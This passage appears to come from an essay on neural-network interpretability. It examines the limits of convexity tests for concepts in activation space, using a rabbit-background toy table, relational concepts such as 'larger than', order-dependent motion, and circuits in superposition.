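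A toy example shows how a negation can fit into a half-space. Suppose a patch has two activations, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if there is a rabbit anywhere in the image, and the second is 1 if the patch is on the rabbit.

| Patch | Rabbit in the image | Patch on the rabbit | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the rabbit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Elsewhere in a rabbit picture | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In a picture without a rabbit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

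The difference is above 0.5 only for the "Elsewhere" patches, so a single flat boundary separates them from the others. This works because attention can carry information about the rabbit to patches that don't show it. It doesn't establish whether the real concept is convex. To test that, one could label all the background patches from pictures with rabbits and calculate a graph score.

A high score would still not mean that people understand the feature. Someone shown a map of where it is active would probably call it "background" and expect it to respond to an empty field. To find the right description, they would have to remove the rabbit and see what changes. Tests that average activations over the whole image wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake either, because every picture of a rabbit mixes patches on the rabbit with patches elsewhere.

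### Concepts without a region

The test doesn't apply to some concepts because they aren't sets of points in the space that a researcher is examining. "Larger than" is a relation between two objects, so no region of single objects corresponds to it. We can create a region by plotting pairs, with the left object's size on one axis and the right object's size on the other. "The left one is larger" is then a half-plane and "the same size" is a straight line, both of which are convex. "Different sizes" isn't convex, because it contains (1, 2) and (2, 1) but not their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5).

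This only helps if the network keeps the two sizes separate somewhere in its activations. It might instead compare them and store only the answer, in which case the images with the answer "yes" occupy a region of activation space but the comparison doesn't. Another network could give the same answers on all the test images by checking which object reaches higher in the picture. Both networks could have equally convex regions for "yes" and still disagree about a tall, thin object beside a short, wide one. To predict each network's answers, a person needs to know the procedure it uses to reach them.

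Concepts that involve an order have a similar problem. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast about Goodfire's research, describes an animation of a walking wolf in which the activations move along with the animal. If the wolf walked backwards through the same poses, the activations would presumably pass through the same points in reverse. "Walking forwards" and "walking backwards" would then fill the same region and differ only in the direction of travel, which a convexity score doesn't measure.

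A circuit is a group of neurons together with the weights that connect them. The weights stay the same for every image, so a circuit isn't a set of images and has no region whose shape can be measured. Cammarata's argument about superposition depends on a fact about such connections. The standard example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination. Measuring the shape of "car" or "dog" could not have shown this, because it is a fact about how the neurons are connected.

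It isn't clear what a test for circuits would measure instead. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers don't yet have a good account of what counts as a circuit or where one ends and another begins. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects something like the block method to suit the residual stream, while attention will need methods that break up the network's weights. Convexity could be part of a test for the blocks, but a component made of weights would need a test of what it does.
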